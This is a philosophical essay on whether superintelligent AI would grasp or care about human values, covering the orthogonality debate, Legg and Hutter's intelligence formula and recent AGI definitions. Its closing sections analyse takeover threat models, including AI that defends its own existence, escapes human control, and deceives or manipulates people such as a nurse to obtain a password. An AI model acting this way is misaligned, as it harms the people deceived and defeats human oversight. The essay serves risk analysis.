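Müller and Cannon think this line is arbitrary. A machine that can work out that a bank robbery is relevant to a game of Go should also be able to work out that the wrongness of robbing banks is relevant.

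The ten inaccessible thoughts are of different kinds, though. One is that stabbing a person hurts, so one should avoid it. The first half is a prediction, and a machine that couldn't make it would have trouble anticipating what people do when it picks up a knife. The thought about world domination is also partly a prediction. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which a Go player could accept simply because inconsistent goals would make it lose games. People who fear superintelligence don't need to claim that it couldn't have these thoughts. The dispute is about the rest, such as the thought that some things matter more than Go.

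Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. It can mean that a machine can consider whether a claim is true, or that it can conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can consider, including whether killing everyone is bad. What it concludes depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad so long as the number of wins stays the same, and a clever machine won't mistakenly conclude that it is. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because its goal has nothing to do with the commandments.

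### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström also denies that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. He sees only ordinary planning, even when a paperclip maximiser decides whether to change its goal. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample.

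This avoids equivocation, but it makes "instrumental" very broad. Tact helps in running a good hospice, and so does knowing when to question one's plans for it. If every mental ability counts as instrumental because it could serve some goal, the label doesn't show whether a mind could have all of them and still care only about paperclips.

Müller and Cannon's own examples give Häggström better support, because in each one someone sets aside an immediate goal to serve a broader goal that doesn't change. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to the general of the army, who keeps redefining what the problem is. The general might decide to lose a battle to win the war, but she is still trying to win, and she can be brilliant at it without ever asking whether the war is just. In the other example, an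 adult lets a child win at chess because the adult's goal is for the child to have a good time.

A Go program could do the same by looking for anything that affects how many games it wins. This search could lead it to banks, power stations and eventually human morality, since people who think robbery is wrong will try to stop it from robbing banks. It would then have a reason to learn all about morality, but no reason to stop judging everything by wins. The line between the two lists is therefore less arbitrary than it looks.

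Häggström is less convincing when he contrasts the machine's steadfastness with people's confusion about their goals. His closest human example of such steadfastness is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts badly want to stop wanting heroin, and a paperclip maximiser has no such wish about paperclips.

He concedes more to moral realism. His treatment of "bad" assumes that its meaning depends on the machine's goal or on a standard that the machine is free to ignore. His "Moral Realism Tall Order", on which a superintelligence would discover moral truths and obey them, would defeat most of his reasoning, as he admits. He is sceptical about it, but thinks we should give it a probability above zero and below one. Suppose we put it at 20%, and think that a superintelligence would be safe if it were true and would have a 10% chance of destroying us if it weren't. The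 overall risk is then 8%. Häggström's conclusion that the risk isn't zero is therefore compatible with taking moral realism quite seriously. (His own estimate of the risk from AI over the next hundred years is roughly 10%.)

The charge of equivocation is much weaker if we restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The premises could be that AI could realistically become able to plan, predict and persuade well enough to escape human control, and that a system could combine those abilities with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon could still reject the second premise by arguing that the same abilities would lead a system to reflect on its goal and improve it. But they would need to show that reflection has this effect, and they can't do that just by pointing out that "intelligence" has two meanings.

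Müller and Cannon are right that the argument for existential risk can't be saved by supposing that a superintelligence would be too narrow to think about ethics. Häggström agrees, because ethical reasoning is one of the domains of interest in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Müller and Cannon also concede that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, though they wouldn't call it superintelligent.

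### A score for every possible mind

Both sides quote a definition from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which says that intelligence measures an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also expressed this definition as a formula.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" treats an environment as anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns both coins. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one, which is right half the time. But an intelligent player who kept seeing two heads would suspect that the coins were biased and change the guess.

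An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it rewards agents that prefer simple explanations, which they consider part of being intelligent.

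Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment, but we can estimate how some agents would compare. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A simple program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well people would do, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

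They don't discuss human values, but their formula gives very little weight to environments with people in them. A hospital full of patients is much more complex than a coin game. If every program for an environment with patients has to begin with the same 1,000-bit description of human beings, the combined weight of all those environments is at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). An agent that learned perfectly everywhere else but earned nothing whenever it met a patient would lose at most that much of its score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the more general complaint that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

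The figure of 1,000 bits is only an illustration. A program might avoid describing people by simulating the laws of physics until hospitals appear, though it would still have to specify which hospital the agent was in. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "patient", environments containing patients would count for much more. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a change of language can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggest using only simple languages, which wouldn't have a command for "patient".

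Under the formula, a system could therefore be almost perfectly intelligent and still be deeply ignorant of what people value, though this doesn't make such a system likely. Only an excellent learner could get a high score, and an excellent learner that spent a month in a hospital would learn a great deal about patients unless its design prevented it.

Indifference wouldn't lower the hospital system's score either, because in this framework the environment supplies the goal. To score the system, we would have to replace its goal of a low death rate with whatever each environment rewards. In an environment that rewarded consent, it would ask every patient. The score measures how well the system could pursue any goal, so we can't use it to find out which goal the system has. A dissenting system might score slightly lower if it refused on principle to earn some of the rewards.

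Loosemore objects that Legg and Hutter try to legislate away the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". He thinks a definition should start from how seven billion people already use the word, and that a more rigorous one is welcome only if it clarifies that meaning. He complains that the new definition lets people call his dopamine nanny intelligent even though it contradicts itself. As we saw, a nanny whose goal is dopamine needn't contradict itself. But the tiny weight the definition gives to people is a better reason for the same objection, since most of us wouldn't consider someone a genius if they excelled at coin games but understood nothing about other people.

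Legg and Hutter could answer that they left people out on purpose. They wanted a measure that wasn't biased towards any species or culture. They also criticise the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, for testing humanness more than intelligence. An alien engineer who had never heard of humans would know nothing about consent, but we wouldn't think her stupid. A measure that doesn't penalise her for this can't also be a good test of whether a machine understands people.

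### Virtually all domains, and the full spectrum

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all domains of interest", and many of the domains that interest us are about people. Whether a system that fails at human values meets the definition depends on how we count domains. If human values are one domain out of 100, the system could still surpass us in the other 99, which is surely virtually all. But a system that can't tell what people want will also do badly at law, teaching, politics, advertising, nursing and writing novels. If 30 of the 100 domains depend on knowing what people want, the system surpasses us in only 70. The ignorant hospital system and the one that misreads its letters would then not be superintelligent, at least until they had learned better.

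The indifferent and dissenting systems don't have this problem. Either could write a moving novel about a patient whose doctors never asked her anything. They could fail to meet Bostrom's definition only if being good at the domain of ethics means caring about the right things or reaching the right conclusions. The definition concerns cognitive performance, so caring probably isn't part of it. Reaching the right conclusions might be, if ethical questions have right answers.

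Pearce sets a much higher standard with his "full-spectrum" superintelligence. All four hospital systems would fail it if they were ordinary digital computers, however well they predicted their patients, because he thinks such computers have no experiences. But a defender of his view, replying under his essay, accepts that an AI without experiences could still "take over the world", in the sense of deciding what the future looks like. Such an AI could not explore new kinds of experience, though that might not matter to it.

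### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Recent definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, are more practical. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores systems on ten abilities, including mathematics, memory, vision and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

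The test includes a little about human values. Two points are for common sense, which requires a system to score more than 80% on an existing set of questions about everyday morality and more than 85% on a set about physical objects. One sample question is whether people would typically get mad if they found out someone had burned children for fun. Two more points are for theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe and how that may differ from one's own beliefs. In the example, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

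GPT-4 earned both points for common sense despite its low total, so by this standard AI knew enough about everyday morality long before it could do most of what an educated adult can. But the standard is not very demanding. If 150 out of 1,000 moral questions were about consent, a system could get them all wrong, answer the rest correctly and pass with 85%. A system could also answer the question about Mary, which concerns what she believes, without any idea of what she wants.

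A system that failed both parts completely could still score 96. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a critical failure. For example, a system could score 90 but be unable to store new memories. They recommend reporting the separate scores too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone should call a system with no lasting memory generally intelligent.

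One response would be to change how we combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the system without memory a zero. But it would hardly change the score of a system that knew nothing about values. That system would lose two points each from general knowledge and reasoning, leaving it with 80% in both and a geometric mean of 95.6%. The gap is hard to see because it is split between two abilities in which the system is otherwise excellent.

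The test also mostly measures what a system can do when asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of this kind leave out autonomous action and don't state whether good answers to prompts are enough. If they are, the indifferent hospital system could get a perfect score on everyday morality and still remove someone's growth without asking them.

Other definitions test reasoning about values even less. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score for generality that gives half its weight to quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning and the other half to sensing and movement. A hospital system with good surgical robots could get the maximum score whatever it thought about consent. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ranking AI in levels based on the percentage of people it outperforms. Whether those levels reflect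 reasoning about values depends entirely on which tasks the testers choose. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A hospital system that was indifferent to its patients might do that more easily than one that cared about them.

The next table compares the definitions, on the assumption that each hospital system is superb at everything outside its gap and has no experiences.

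| Requirement | Ignorance | Domain-limited irrationality | Indifference | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward over all environments | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless it refuses many rewards |
| Better than people in virtually all domains | Doubtful | Doubtful | Passes | Passes, unless it must also be right |
| Able to reflect on its goals and revise them | Possibly | Possibly | Only if it can question its goal | Passes |
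| Full-spectrum understanding of experience | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Passes or narrowly fails | Passes or narrowly fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reasoning, sensing and movement | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

People can reasonably choose among these definitions for different purposes. A sum over every computable environment is little help to a psychologist comparing machines with students, and a theorist who wants to compare all possible minds has little use for a question about crisps. But the choice of definition doesn't change how much danger the hospital system poses to a patient, even though the system fails Pearce's test and passes Bostrom's.

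### Which abilities would be dangerous?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that could matter a great deal and might arrive before AGI. One could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Another could carry out a long cyberattack on power grids or banks. A third could do all the work of AI research without human help and produce much more capable successors. They also describe AI that could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. None of these definitions includes understanding what people value.

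Some tasks, such as working out how a virus binds to a cell, do not require an understanding of human values. Finding a flaw in a power station's software mostly requires reading code, and designing a better learning algorithm mostly requires mathematics and experiment. The hospital system that lacks this understanding could be very good at all three.

Other work requires knowing what people value. Suppose a system wants to buy a laundry. The owner would accept £400,000 but cares most about keeping her twelve employees in work. A system that knows this offers £400,000 and guarantees their jobs, which costs it another £30,000. A system that thinks sellers want only money raises its offer to £600,000, and she still refuses. Persuasion also requires this knowledge, since an argument has to appeal to something the listener cares about. So does deception, because a lie works best when people want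 to believe it or are afraid not to.

Technical plans often depend on people to deliver chemicals, approve payments or give away passwords. A plan might have a technical part with a 90% chance of working, but also require the system to deceive five people. A system that understands people well enough to deceive each of them 95% of the time would have about a 70% chance of completing the whole plan. One that understands them badly and succeeds only half the time would have about a 3% chance. If the plan required no deception, both systems would have a 90% chance. Ignorance of human values therefore handicaps a system only when it depends on people.

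A system doesn't need to understand values in every sense to manipulate people. A system trying to get a nurse's password would benefit from knowing that she is worried about a patient and hates filling in forms, but not much from knowing what she would value after years of reflection. It could be completely wrong about that, and about what is worth valuing, and still be exceptionally persuasive.

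Both systems can injure people, but the ignorant one has no reason to hide what it has done, while the indifferent one can also talk people out of complaining. The indifferent system has every ability on the list, whether or not we call it generally intelligent. The ignorant system would come closer to matching what the indifferent one can do if machines replaced workers such as delivery drivers, bank clerks and nurses, because its plans would then involve fewer people it could misunderstand.
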